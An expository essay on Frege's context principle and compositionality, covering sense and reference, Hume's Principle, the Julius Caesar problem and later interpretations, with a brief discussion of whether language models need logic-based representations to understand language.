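# Frege's context principle and the argument that artificial language understanding needs a compositional, logic-based theory of meaning

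## Two principles about meaning and the question they raise for machines

Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), a German mathematician and logician, stated the context principle in 1884 in *The Foundations of Arithmetic*, a book about what numbers are. In the introduction he promised "never to ask for the meaning of a word in isolation" and to look instead at its context, the sentence in which it occurs. Stainton, in *The Context Principle*, also quotes a blunter remark from later in the book: "Only in a proposition have the words really a meaning." (Frege's German word *Satz* covers both "sentence" and "proposition".) Interpreters still disagree about whether the principle is advice on how to investigate meaning, as in the introduction, or a claim about words themselves, as in the later remark. Ludwig Wittgenstein and W. V. Quine both endorsed it in some form, and Stainton calls it a near truism of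 the philosophy of language.

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of the parts of a complex expression, such as a phrase or sentence, and the way those parts combine determine the meaning of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), most current work in semantics, the study of linguistic meaning, assumes this principle. "Determine" here means that once the meanings of the parts and their arrangement are fixed, the meaning of the whole is fixed too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example of "Sally perspires" and "Sally sweats". If "perspires" and "sweats" mean the same, the two sentences must also mean the same, because they combine parts with the same meanings in the same way.

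The logician Richard Montague gave the idea a mathematical form in 1970. Write m(e) for the meaning of an expression e, and let F be a rule of grammar that joins two expressions a and b into a larger one, as when "Caesar" and "conquered Gaul" make a sentence. The language is compositional if every such rule F has a partner G that works on meanings, so that

m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

In words, a person who knows the two meanings and G can work out the meaning of the sentence without any other information. Philosophers often attribute this principle to Frege too, although scholars dispute how far he held it. He gave the best-known reason for it around 1914, when he wrote that people can understand sentences they have never heard because they can build the sense of a sentence out of parts that correspond to its words. For example, hardly anyone has seen the sentence "There is a cauliflower-shaped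 spacecraft from Saturn on television", but any English speaker who knows the words understands it at once.

The two principles seem to conflict. Take "Jupiter has four moons". A reader who follows the context principle asks what "four" means by looking at what it does in this sentence and in similar ones, such as "Jupiter has no moons". Considering "four" alone is likely to bring up a mental picture, perhaps of four dots, and Frege thought it was a mistake to treat such pictures as meanings, above all with number words. A reader who follows compositionality starts with the meanings of "Jupiter", "has", "four" and "moons" and works out the meaning of the sentence from how they fit together. The meaning of the word therefore seems to depend on the meaning of the sentence, and vice versa. Whether this is really circular depends on what kind of priority the context principle gives to sentences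 and compositionality gives to words.

### Sense, reference and belief

Both principles concern "meaning", but Frege came to think that this word covered two different things. In an 1892 essay, he distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The evening star" and "the morning star" both refer to the planet Venus but present it differently, which is why astronomers learned something from "The evening star is the morning star" but not from "The evening star is the evening star".

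Frege distinguished the sense of a word, which people can share, from the ideas it happens to call up in one person's mind. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) recounts his comparison with a person who looks at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the reference. The image on the glass inside the telescope is like the sense. It shows the moon from one side only, but anyone who looks through the eyepiece can use it. The image on the observer's retina is like the ideas, because it belongs to that observer alone. Frege also extended the distinction between sense and reference to whole sentences. The sense of a sentence is the thought it expresses, and its reference is its truth value, true or false.

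Frege had not yet distinguished sense from reference in 1884, so his readers have to decide whether the context principle governs sense, reference or both. Stainton reports that they disagree.

Reports of what people believe show why the distinction matters for reasoning. "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" refer to the same city, and Frege counted both as names. In most sentences, one can replace the other without changing whether the sentence is true. If Madrid has three million inhabitants, so does the capital of Spain. Saba (2023), in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, gives an example where this fails. If John thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain, exchanging the names gives the result that John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid, which is absurd and not what he thinks. Frege's explanation was that words in such a report refer to their usual sense instead of the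 city. The two names have different senses, so exchanging them changes the reference.

Later logicians reworked the distinction in terms of extension and intension. An expression's extension is what it actually applies to. A name's extension is its bearer, the extension of a predicate such as "is a city" is the set of all cities, and a sentence's extension is its truth value. An expression's intension determines what it would apply to in each possible situation, and logicians usually model it as a function from possible situations to extensions. Rudolf Carnap worked this out in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" have the same extension but different intensions. If the Spanish court had settled permanently in Valladolid, "the capital of Spain" would now apply to Valladolid, but "Madrid" would still apply to Madrid.

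Senses are finer than intensions, so two expressions can share an intension and still differ in sense. "16" and "the positive square root of 256" refer to the same number in every possible situation, so they have the same intension and the same extension. But a child can learn that 7 + 9 is 16 without learning that it is the square root of 256, so the expressions differ in sense. Saba uses nearly the same example but treats the difference as one of intension, which is a looser usage than Carnap's. Readers of the AI literature can expect to meet both usages.

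### Logical form

Frege's subject was thought, and he came to language reluctantly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* quotes his 1918 complaint that "one fights against language" to get at thought. His remedy was an artificial notation, the *Begriffsschrift* or "concept-script", which makes explicit the structure that matters for reasoning. Modern formal logic descends from it.

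The logical form of a sentence is a formula that makes explicit the structure on which the truth of the sentence and its inferences depend. Take "Somebody loves everybody", which on one reading has this form:

∃x ∀y Loves(x, y)

The symbol ∃ stands for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", so the formula means that there is a person x such that, for every person y, x loves y. Since y can be anyone, it follows that the same person x loves both Maria and John.

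English allows another reading of the sentence, on which everyone has somebody who loves them:

∀y ∃x Loves(x, y)

The inference fails here because Maria may have one admirer and John another. The English words and their order are the same in both cases, but a different quantifier, "somebody" or "everybody", governs the other in each. Logicians call this a scope ambiguity. A reader must resolve it to know what follows from the sentence, and the formula makes the chosen reading explicit.

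Many linguists hold that each English sentence has an underlying form roughly like these formulas, and that compositionality applies to that form. Others, as the Stanford encyclopedia's entry explains, derive both readings from the spoken or written sentence without any hidden level. So a person can accept compositionality and still doubt that sentences have underlying logical forms.

### Two kinds of machine

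A symbolic system computes by applying rules to discrete, structured expressions whose parts remain identifiable. Suppose a program holds the expression Capital(Madrid, Spain) and a rule that Capital(x, y) implies LocatedIn(x, y). The program matches the expression against the rule, substitutes "Madrid" for x and "Spain" for y, and adds LocatedIn(Madrid, Spain) to its store. The rule applies to symbols by their position in the expression, so it would work the same way for Paris and France. Afterwards, a programmer can find the symbol "Madrid" in the store and trace which fact and which rule produced the new entry. Databases and theorem provers work like this, and so did much of early artificial intelligence. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a classical symbolic architecture has compositional structure from the start, and its processes respond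 to that structure, whereas a neural network has no such built-in machinery.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and stores what it has learned in numerical weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the network computes the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability. Developers run this procedure over trillions of words. Most language models today are transformers, in which every token starts as a generic list of numbers, called a vector, and an operation called attention revises that vector at each layer by mixing in information from other tokens. In Schüle's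 example, the word "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". Developers don't write a symbol for Madrid or a rule about capitals into such a model. To make a chatbot, they train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner warn against the common mistake of inferring from the training task that a trained model can only predict tokens. What a system computes is a separate question from how it came about, and only studying the trained model can settle it.

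### The question and the two main answers

Does the context principle, alone or together with compositionality, give a reason to think that a machine needs logic-like representations to understand language? "Logic-like" here means discrete expressions structured like the formulas above, which the machine processes using rules that depend on that structure.

The principles do not settle this by themselves. Frege's rule concerns words and sentences, and Montague's equation relates expressions to meanings; neither describes the machinery inside a speaker or a computer. An argument from these principles to the design of machines therefore needs a further premise linking the meanings of a language to the workings of whatever understands it, and most of the dispute is about that premise. The usual link is the ability to understand new sentences, which Frege explained by the way their parts combine.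 Language models challenge that explanation because they too handle sentences that nobody has written before. According to the Stanford encyclopedia's entry, revised in November 2025, it is an open question whether the models do so by means of anything like a compositional semantics. If they do not, competence with new sentences is possible without compositional processing, and a familiar argument for compositionality is somewhat weaker.

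One main answer is yes, and its most direct advocate is Walid Saba, who wrote his 2023 paper at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI. He holds that language models do not understand language, and that understanding requires symbolic representations tied to an ontology, an explicit hierarchy of the types of things that exist and the relations between them. In *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024), he cites the context principle by name to support the idea that researchers can discover such an ontology by analysing how people use words. He also draws on a 1988 argument against neural networks by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, which rests on compositional structure and does not need the context principle.

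The opposing answer is that a language model can arrive at meaning through context, without built-in logical formulas. This view comes from distributional semantics, which represents a word's meaning by the linguistic contexts in which the word occurs. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has developed the view furthest on the relation between word and context. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2026), he argues that the transformer embodies a new theory of how the two interact. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that the models succeed in interpreting sentences. Schüle agrees with this view only in part. He finds that the vectors inside language models share several features with Frege's senses, but holds that models trained on text alone have no direct reference to the world.

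## What Frege used the context principle to do

Frege stated the context principle four times in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*), and his wording shifts. In the introduction, it is a rule against asking for the meaning of a word in isolation. He adopted it with two other rules, which were to keep the psychological apart from the logical and concepts apart from objects. In section 60, he says more bluntly that words really have a meaning only in a sentence, and in section 62 he repeats this without the "really". In section 106, where he looks back over the book, he states it as a rule about explanation: the meaning of a word "is not to be explained in isolation".

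Cariani (2017), in *A Context Principle for the 21st Century*, points out that sections 60 and 62 are about when words have meanings, while section 106 is about how to explain those meanings. The introduction fits either reading. The difference matters because a word might have a meaning on its own even if nobody could explain that meaning without describing what the word does in sentences. Even section 60 has passages that support each reading. Frege wrote there that it is enough for the sentence as a whole to have a sense, since its parts then get their content too, but a few lines later he denied that a number word designates anything outside a sentence.

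Frege's use of the context principle is better evidence of what he meant by it than the wording, which doesn't settle the question. He used it to keep psychology out of arithmetic and to explain how people can refer to numbers.

### Against mental pictures

Frege's main opponents explained mathematics through the workings of the mind, an approach called psychologism. The Viennese pathologist Salomon Stricker, for example, held that ideas of number depend on muscular sensations, and reported that the word "hundred" brought only the sign 100 to his mind. Frege replied that someone else might picture the letter C, and that such pictures matter as little to the number as a blackboard and a piece of chalk. If the picture were the meaning, two people who agreed that 50 + 50 = 100 might be agreeing about different things. Mathematical truths could also change as minds evolved. Frege imagined an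 astronomer who dares not calculate about the distant past, in case 2 × 2 was 5 then and only became 4 through natural selection.

Frege thought that anyone who ignores the context principle is "almost forced" to take mental pictures as the meanings of words. Someone who considers the word "three" on its own finds no object to point to, so they look inward and take the picture they find there as its meaning.

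Frege gave several arguments that mental pictures are not the meanings of number words. Someone who pictures the printed word "gold" and is asked how many letters it has will answer four, but the picture need not change when the number comes to mind, so the number was not a feature of the picture. The problem is worse with zero. A person who tries to imagine zero visible stars may imagine a clouded sky, but nothing in that picture corresponds to "star" or to "zero".

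A word can also have meaning without a good mental picture to go with it. Frege's example was the Earth, which nobody can picture as they know it to be. People instead imagine a ball of moderate size, which they know to be very different from the Earth. They still make confident and correct judgements about how large the Earth is, and those judgements are about the Earth, not the picture that accompanies them.

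His other example was the infinitesimal, the infinitely small quantity dx that appears in calculus. Considered alone, "dx" seems to call for a line segment with two distinct ends and an infinitely small length, and no one can produce or imagine one. In a footnote Frege said that this is the wrong task. What mathematicians need to define is the sense of an equation such as

df(x) = g(x) dx.

For f(x) = x², the equation is d(x²) = 2x dx. A modern textbook can explain it without mentioning infinitely small lengths. If x grows by a small amount h, then x² grows by 2xh + h². The ratio of the growth in x² to the growth in x is 2x + h, which gets as close as one likes to 2x as h shrinks. This gives the whole equation a definite sense and "dx" a use in it, although nobody has said what "dx" stands for on its own.

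Frege wanted to avoid treating numbers either as mental pictures or as physical things. John Stuart Mill took the physical view when he based the number three on the observation that some collections of objects can be split into a pair and a single thing. Frege objected that this account would fail if everything in the world were nailed down, because nothing could then be separated. He also pointed out that a clock can strike three, although the strokes do not form a visible arrangement that anyone could pull apart. In section 106 he wrote that he believed only the context principle makes it possible to avoid the physical view without falling into the psychological one.

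That is a strong claim, and Frege did little to defend it. Janssen, in *Frege, contextuality and compositionality*, observes that Frege never argues for the principle itself and offers in its favour only that its consequences suit him. Frege qualifies even the consequence he cared about most with an "almost". A philosopher could ask about "three" in isolation and answer that it stands for an abstract object that people know without pictures. Frege's examples show that a word can be meaningful when no picture fits it, but not that only attention to sentences can protect a philosopher from psychologism.

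Frege also denied that thinking is nothing more than handling signs correctly. In the introduction, he wrote that one can use numerals mechanically, as one can speak like a parrot, but that this hardly deserves the name of thinking. He added that this mechanical use is possible only because real thinking has already developed the notation to a point where it "thinks for one".

### How sentences can give us numbers

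At the start of section 62, Frege asked how people can think about numbers if they cannot perceive or picture them. He answered with the context principle. If number words mean something only in sentences, then we must explain the sense of sentences that contain them. There are a great many such sentences, so Frege next narrowed down which ones to explain.

Frege had already argued that number words are names of objects. "Jupiter has four moons" (astronomers knew of four in 1884) can be reworded as "The number of Jupiter's moons is four". Here "is" means "is the same as", as in "Columbus is the discoverer of America", unlike the "is" in "The sky is blue". If a word names an object, something must settle whether that object is the same as another, even if people cannot always find out. Frege therefore had to start by explaining identity sentences of the form "The number of Fs is the same as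 the number of Gs". He had to do so without using the word "number", since the explanation would otherwise presuppose what it was meant to supply.

Frege found what he needed in a remark of David Hume's, and philosophers now call the result Hume's Principle. Write #F for the number of Fs:

#F = #G ↔ F ≈ G

The sign ↔ means "if and only if", and F ≈ G means that some relation R pairs the Fs with the Gs one to one, with nothing left over on either side. Written out in full, F ≈ G is

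∃R [∀x(Fx → ∃!y(Gy ∧ Rxy)) ∧ ∀y(Gy → ∃!x(Fx ∧ Rxy))],

where ∃! stands for "there is exactly one". Frege's illustration was a waiter who wants as many knives as plates on a table. He does not need to count either. He lays one knife to the right of each plate and checks that every knife lies to the right of a plate. Suppose the plates are A, B and C and the knives are k, l and m. The relation "lies immediately to the right of" pairs k with A, l with B and m with C, so the number of knives is the same as the number of plates. If the waiter puts down a fourth knife, no relation will do, because three plates can take only three partners. The identity sentence is then false.

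Frege defined "one to one" without using the number one. A relation R is one to one if y and z are the same thing whenever x has R to both, and x and w are the same thing whenever both have R to y. This definition uses only identity and general logic. The principle also works for zero, which we cannot picture. If there are no visible stars and no visible comets, nothing is left over on either side, so the number of visible stars is the same as the number of visible comets.

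Frege compared this way of introducing objects with an example from geometry to show that it had precedent. The direction of line a is the same as the direction of line b if and only if a and b are parallel. He thought that people can picture parallel lines but not a direction apart from the line. They get the concept of direction by dividing up the content of "a is parallel to b" differently, so that it becomes an identity between two new objects.

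### The Julius Caesar problem

Frege then raised a doubt about his own proposal. The definition of direction can be used to settle whether the direction of a is the direction of b, but not whether the direction of the Earth's axis is England. Nobody will confuse the two, he said, but that is not because of the definition. In section 56, he had raised a similar objection to an earlier attempt to define the numbers one after another, which left open whether Julius Caesar is a number. Both objections are now known as the "Julius Caesar problem".

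Adding that something is a direction only if it is the direction of some line does not solve the problem. To use this clause to show that the sentence about England is false, one must already know whether "England is the direction of b" is true for any line b, which is the question the clause was meant to settle.

Heck (1997), in *The Julius Caesar Objection*, explains why it matters whether Hume's Principle can tell us that Caesar is not a number. Everyone knows that he is not, so their grasp of numbers must include something that Hume's Principle does not supply. It is also unclear why "the number of Fs" should count as a name, since the whole sentence "The number of Fs is the number of Gs" may be just an idiomatic way of saying that the Fs and the Gs pair off. If the phrase is a name, one should be able to replace it with a variable, and "x is the number of Gs" should then be true or false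 of any object, including Caesar. But Hume's Principle gives no sense to "Caesar is the number of Gs". This is a serious problem for the constructive use of the context principle, because it suggests that one can fix the sense of many sentences containing a word without securing an object for the word to stand for.

Frege could not answer the objection, so he turned to an explicit definition:

#F = the extension of the concept "equinumerous with F".

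Two concepts are equinumerous when the things that fall under them can be paired one to one. Frege defined the number of Fs as the extension of "equinumerous with F", which contains every concept with as many instances as F. The number of the plates A, B and C is then the collection of all three-instance concepts, including "knife on the table" before the waiter added a fourth knife. Zero is the number of the concept "not identical with itself", which nothing falls under, and one is the number of the concept "identical with 0", which only zero falls under. Whether Caesar is a number now depends on whether he is an extension of this kind. Frege assumed that his readers knew what extensions are and did not explain them.

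Frege used the explicit definition, given in section 68, to derive Hume's Principle, and then relied on that principle for the rest of his arithmetic. Near the end of the book, he wrote that he attached no decisive importance to bringing in extensions. He restated the context principle in section 106, after giving the definition, so he evidently did not think the definition had refuted it.

### What Russell's paradox destroyed

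In *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, published in two volumes in 1893 and 1903, Frege set out to give fully formal proofs, and for these he needed a law about extensions. He called it Basic Law V. Applied to concepts, and with ext(F) for the extension of F, it is

ext(F) = ext(G) ↔ ∀x(Fx ↔ Gx).

According to Basic Law V, two concepts have the same extension if and only if the same things fall under them. The law has the same form as Hume's Principle, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege with a contradiction that follows from it. Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under", and let r be the extension of R. Then r falls under R if and only if it does not. Suppose r falls under R. Then r is the extension of some concept F that r does not fall under. But F and R have the same extension, so by Basic Law V the same things fall under both, and r does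 not fall under R. Suppose instead that r does not fall under R. Then r is the extension of a concept that it does not fall under, namely R, so it does fall under R.

Heck reports that the axioms of arithmetic follow from Hume's Principle in second-order logic, which allows statements about all concepts as well as all objects, and that the resulting theory, unlike the one based on Basic Law V, is presumably consistent. Frege knew that his own proofs needed Basic Law V only to derive Hume's Principle. In a letter to Russell, he considered dropping the law and keeping the principle, but remarked only that this raised different difficulties from those of Basic Law V. Heck thinks he must have meant the Caesar problem, the question of whether Julius Caesar is a number. If so, the problem that had led Frege to introduce extensions later made it harder for him to give them up.

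### The attempt to prove that every expression refers

The *Basic Laws* also contains Frege's most technical use of the idea behind the context principle, in sections 29 to 31, where he tried to prove that every expression in his notation refers to exactly one thing. By then he regarded sentences too as names, each referring to one of two truth values, the True or the False. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic* explains that he took a concept to be a function that yields a truth value for every object. "Happy", for instance, yields the True for anyone who is happy and the False for everything else.

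Linnebo (2004), in *Frege's Proof of Referentiality*, reconstructs the argument. It rests on two criteria, which in simplified form are:

- A name *a* refers if *f*(*a*) refers for every predicate *f* that refers.
- A predicate *f* refers if *f*(*a*) refers for every name *a* that refers.

Each criterion depends on the other. Frege saw this and said that they could not serve as definitions, only as a way to extend the stock of referring names step by step. Linnebo accepts this description and reads Frege as testing each new expression only in combination with expressions he has already admitted, not with every expression that could possibly refer. Testing a new name with every such expression would never end, since some of the combinations would themselves be new names that needed testing.

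Frege begins with names for the True and the False, which he assumes refer. He then adds negation. Putting the name of a truth value after "not" gives an expression that also stands for a truth value, so "not" refers too. The signs for "if … then" and "is identical with" refer in the same way, and so do the quantifiers, because "for every x, f(x)" stands for the True if f holds of everything and for the False otherwise.

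The sign for "the extension of" is harder because it produces names for objects that were not there before. Frege reduced the question to whether identity sentences about extensions have truth values. Basic Law V appears to guarantee that they do, since it makes "ext(F) = ext(G)" true exactly when ∀x(Fx ↔ Gx) is. But "every x" includes the extensions themselves, so to evaluate the right side, one must already know which extensions are identical, which the left side was supposed to settle. Linnebo locates the error in this last substantial step and considers the step-by-step method itself sound.

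The method can secure reference to abstract objects when the right side does not involve those objects. It works for directions, because whether two lines are parallel depends only on lines. It does not work for numbers, the objects Frege cared about most, even though Hume's Principle is consistent. Frege defined one as the number of the concept "identical with 0", so the things he counts include numbers, and the question of which numbers are identical again comes up on both sides. The method would work if one forbade counting numbers, but Frege proved that the numbers never run out by counting the numbers from 0 to n to get n + 1. Without that step, Linnebo notes, one can no longer prove that every number has a successor, and the principle would hold even if there were no numbers beyond 0 and 1.

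### Did Frege keep the principle?

Frege went on publishing for almost four decades after 1884, but the familiar wording of the principle no longer appears in his writings. The American philosopher Michael Resnik concluded in 1967 that Frege had given the principle up. Frege's later views give further reasons to think so. Janssen reads the *Foundations* as giving meanings only to whole sentences, but finds that the 1892 essay on sense and reference allows at least some expressions inside a sentence to have meanings. Frege also came to count sentences as names of truth values, which made it unclear why sentences should have a special role. His later remarks about building the sense of a sentence out of parts also seem to be evidence that he had moved away from the principle.

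Michael Dummett, the British philosopher who did most to put the context principle at the centre of Frege studies, argued that a version of it survived in Frege's later work. His best evidence is the proof in the *Basic Laws*. Resnik denied that the sections containing this proof explain reference through context. Linnebo agrees with Dummett that they do, but disagrees with him that the explanation is viciously circular. *Sense, meaning and context principle in Frege* goes further, defending the view that Frege never abandoned the principle.

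Cariani takes the middle position that Frege stopped relying on the principle openly but may still have relied on the same insight. This fits the evidence best. The criteria in the *Basic Laws* make a name's reference depend on what happens when it combines with other expressions, which is hard to explain if Frege had dropped the idea altogether. But they require every complex expression containing the name to refer, whether or not it is a sentence, so they do not give sentences the priority that made the 1884 rule distinctive.

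## How Milne, Dummett and others read the context principle

Frege's use of the context principle rules out some interpretations of it but is consistent with many others. Pelletier's *Did Frege Believe Frege's Principle?* (2001) lists at least seven, including three from Michael Dummett. They range from the view that Frege was only advising mathematicians on how to handle numbers to the view that he had discovered where all linguistic meaning comes from. The second view might have far more implications for machines than the first, which would have very few.

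### Whether a word means anything on its own

In section 62 of the *Foundations*, Frege wrote that words mean something only in a sentence. Taken literally, this implies that "four" has a meaning in "Jupiter has four moons" but none when it stands alone. Janssen argues that Frege meant this literally in 1884. He even ascribes to Frege an extreme version in which only whole sentences have meanings, so that even words within a sentence have none.

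Janssen's evidence is how Frege treated expressions for things that nobody can picture, such as the infinitesimal dx, the ordinary numbers and, in section 84, the infinite number ∞₁. A sentence of the form "The number of Fs is ∞₁" means that some relation pairs the Fs one to one with the finite numbers. The even numbers are an example, since 0 pairs with 0, 2 with 1, 4 with 2 and so on. Frege thought this gave the whole sentence a clear sense, whether or not anyone could form an idea of infinitely many objects. Janssen also finds no place in the book where Frege explains a sentence by first working out the meaning of a word.

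Section 84 is poor evidence for the extreme version, though. Frege concluded there that the sense of such sentences is enough to guarantee the symbol ∞₁ a meaning, so he evidently thought it had one. His explicit definition of number is even harder to reconcile with that version, because it assigns an object to every number word.

On a milder literal reading, words have meanings, but only in a sentence. Cariani compares this with music. Nobody can tell whether a G sharp is a dominant, the fifth note of a scale, without knowing the scale, and perhaps words need sentences in the same way. He rejects the comparison because of names. Someone who thinks that a name means its bearer can say what "Michelle Obama" means by pointing to her. Someone who follows Frege's later theory will add a sense, but still doesn't need to mention any particular sentence. One could reply that the name came to stand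 for her only through its use in sentences, but even if it did, it could keep its meaning outside them.

The literal reading also fails to rule out psychologism, which is what Frege wanted the principle to do. Even if words lose their meanings outside sentences, someone could still believe that "three", whenever it occurs in a sentence, means a mental picture of three dots.

Other interpreters take Frege to mean that a word's meaning is what it adds to the meanings of sentences. Janssen illustrates this with "whether". Few people could say what "whether" means by itself, but everyone can say what "John knows whether Mary is coming" implies. If she is coming, John knows she is, and if she isn't, he knows she isn't. A linguist can use such judgements to work out what "whether" adds.

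Working backwards can also show that a phrase does not name anything. Stainton gives the example of Bertrand Russell's 1905 analysis of "The king of France is bald", which mentions the king of a country that has none. Anyone who considers "the king of France" on its own is likely to look for something it stands for, and may end up with an unreal king who is somehow either bald or not. Russell began with the whole sentence, which he took to mean that there is exactly one king of France and that he is bald:

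∃x (King(x) ∧ ∀y (King(y) → y = x) ∧ Bald(x))

Nothing in this formula names the king. The phrase affects what the sentence means, and the sentence is false, but the phrase doesn't need to stand for an object. Frege did not analyse such phrases this way. He counted them as names, and he held that an ordinary sentence containing a name without a bearer is neither true nor false, as Milne explains in *Frege's folly* (2010).

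Cariani accepts that this idea of contribution is part of what Frege meant but thinks it is too weak to be all of it, because almost every modern theory of meaning satisfies it. Even a follower of psychologism could satisfy it, by holding that the meaning of a sentence is a large mental picture to which "three" adds three dots. To exclude this, Frege would have needed a further claim about what sentences mean, for instance that a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it is true.

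According to Stainton, nearly everyone agrees that Frege meant the principle at least as a method for finding out what a word means by comparing sentences. Gregory Currie also called the principle methodological, in a 1982 book that Pelletier quotes. He took Frege to be asking for explanations of words that fit the judgements people intuitively accept.

The strongest support for this methodological reading is in Frege's introduction, where he lists the principle among the rules he will follow. The reading fits section 62 less well, because there Frege uses the principle to explain how people can think about numbers at all. Advice on where to look for a word's meaning can explain that only if looking there is also enough to find an object that the word refers to.

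### Why sentences might come first

Dummett tried to explain why sentences are special. A person can use a sentence to assert something, ask a question or give an order. In Dummett's view, someone who says only "Etna" has done none of these. He borrowed a comparison from the later Wittgenstein, who wrote that naming a thing is like putting a chess piece on the board, which is not yet a move. A speaker needs a sentence to make a move in the language. Dummett concluded that the sense of a word can consist only in what the word contributes to the content of sentences, because people can't do anything else with the word. This gives the idea of contribution a justification that Frege never supplied.

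Some philosophers have gone further and used the same thought to explain where meaning comes from. Their claim is metasemantic, which means that it concerns why an expression has the meaning it has. Cariani illustrates the difference with a stop sign. The red octagon means that drivers must stop, and it means this because a traffic authority established the convention and enforces it. Only the second half of that sentence is metasemantic. Stainton sets out the corresponding argument about words roughly as follows:

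1. An expression has its most basic kind of meaning because of what people can do by using it.
2. Sentences are the only expressions that people can use on their own to do anything.
3. So only sentences have this basic kind of meaning, and words have meaning because of their role in sentences.

Some expressions must have meaning in the basic way. If every expression got its meaning from a larger one, the explanation would never end.

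The conclusion may seem to require that children understand every sentence of their language before they understand any word, which is impossible because there are infinitely many sentences. Stainton describes two answers. Dummett separated the philosophical question of what gives words their meanings from the psychological question of how people learn them. The other answer is that children learn a small stock of simple sentences from the way people use them, work out what each word contributes, and then use those words to understand new sentences.

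A more surprising consequence is that there may be no fact about what a particular word means. Take the Spanish sentence "María no fuma", "María doesn't smoke". The natural analysis assigns María to "María", negation to "no" and smoking to "fuma". One could instead assign María to "María no" and not smoking to "fuma", and the whole sentence would mean the same. Other sentences containing "fuma" count against this second assignment, but Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that compensating changes throughout the language can preserve the meaning of every sentence. If word meaning comes only from sentences, nothing could make one assignment correct and the others wrong.

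Frege may never have believed that word meanings depend on sentence meanings. Pelletier calls this view "semantic holism" and finds no evidence for it anywhere in Frege's published or unpublished writings. He thinks later philosophers read their own ideas into a few of Frege's striking phrases, a habit he calls "precursoritis". Cariani adds that Frege didn't need a general theory of why words mean what they do for his argument in sections 58 to 60. Frege was trying to show that a word can refer to something nobody can picture, so he only had to establish that this is possible.

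Stainton also distinguishes a psychological reading, according to which people can understand a word only when it occurs in a sentence. Dummett discussed a weaker form. On this form, a person can know what "Spain" means without thinking of a sentence, just as someone can know French while asleep, but they use that knowledge only in grasping the sense of a whole sentence. Of all the readings, the psychological one would bear most directly on machines, since it concerns what happens in whoever understands the words.

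### The objection from "Nice dress"

People often talk in fragments. Stainton imagines seeing a woman in a lovely garment and saying "Nice dress" to his wife, or holding up a letter and saying "From Spain". Neither phrase is a sentence, but his listener understands both.

If people use words outside sentences, the methodological reading is too strict in forbidding researchers ever to consider them that way, but it needs only a small change. Stainton proposes that one should never consider a word *only* in isolation, which is still enough to stop people from mistaking mental pictures for meanings. It may also still be true that the meaning of "dress" is what it adds to sentences, but Dummett's reason for saying so no longer holds, because people can also use the word outside sentences.

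The metasemantic argument is harder to defend, because its second premise fails if a speaker can tell someone where a letter came from by saying only "From Spain", as speakers do. The conclusion could still be true, but it needs a different argument. Compositionality doesn't provide one, since it only requires the meanings of words and sentences to fit together, whatever their source. The case for indeterminacy is also weaker, because if people sometimes use "fuma" by itself, that use may help to decide between assignments that the sentences leave open.

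Sentence fragments count most against the literal and psychological readings. If listeners understand "Nice dress", then those words have a meaning outside a sentence and people can grasp it there. The main reply, which Stainton associates with the philosopher Jason Stanley, is that the speaker produced a full sentence that only sounds shorter. But it is hard to say which sentence, since "That is a nice dress" and "She is wearing a nice dress" would fit equally well.

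Children are a further difficulty for the psychological reading, because they say things like "doggie" long before they speak in sentences. A defender can claim that these children already understand sentences, or that a child's "doggie" is itself a sentence meaning "There is a dog" and so is not the same word as the adult's. Stainton finds both implausible. Small children do understand more than they can say, but the first claim is true only if every child already understands sentences when they say their first word.

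A version of the principle that concerns thoughts rather than sentences avoids the objection. Someone who says "From Spain" about a letter conveys the complete thought that the letter is from Spain without using a complete sentence. Kant held that judging is more basic than perceiving individual things. Stainton argues that doctrines of this kind support the priority of whole thoughts but imply nothing about the grammar of the expressions that convey them.

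Frege himself said something similar late in life. In notes from 1919, which Milne quotes, he wrote that he came by the parts of a thought "by analysing the thought" rather than by beginning with concepts and putting them together. Milne also points out that Frege worked quite differently in the *Basic Laws*, where his proof that every expression refers builds up from simple signs. The 1919 remark is therefore uncertain evidence for what he thought in the years between.

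### What number words refer to

In the 1950s, Dummett used the context principle against nominalists, who deny that there are abstract objects. George Duke explains the argument in a chapter also called *The Context Principle*. Nominalists such as Nelson Goodman would not accept a name as legitimate until someone showed them what it stands for. Dummett replied that this demand comes from considering the name apart from sentences.

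The British philosopher Crispin Wright made this idea the basis of a theory of arithmetic in 1983. He and his colleague Bob Hale are known as neo-Fregeans because they revived Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from Hume's Principle. They take the context principle to be mainly about reference, and Ebert (2015), in *Dummett's Criticism of the Context Principle*, divides their version into two claims:

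- If a singular term occurs in a true sentence of the appropriate kind, then it refers to an object.
- One can tell whether an expression is a singular term by linguistic tests, without first finding an object for it to refer to.

A singular term is an expression that purports to pick out one thing, such as "Mont Blanc" or "the number of plates". The restriction to appropriate sentences is necessary because "John believes that Santa Claus is kind" can be true although there is no Santa Claus.

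If the waiter can pair the plates with the knives, the sentence "The number of plates is the same as the number of knives" is true by Hume's Principle. "The number of plates" behaves like a name in this sentence, so by the two claims it refers to an object. For Wright, someone who accepts all this and still asks whether there is *really* such an object is asking for the meaning of the phrase in isolation, which Frege told his readers never to do.

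Nominalists can accept the first claim and still deny that numbers exist. Hartry Field, for example, thinks that the relevant sentences of arithmetic are not true, in which case it does not follow that their terms refer. The context principle therefore supports the existence of numbers only if we also have a reason to believe that arithmetic is true.

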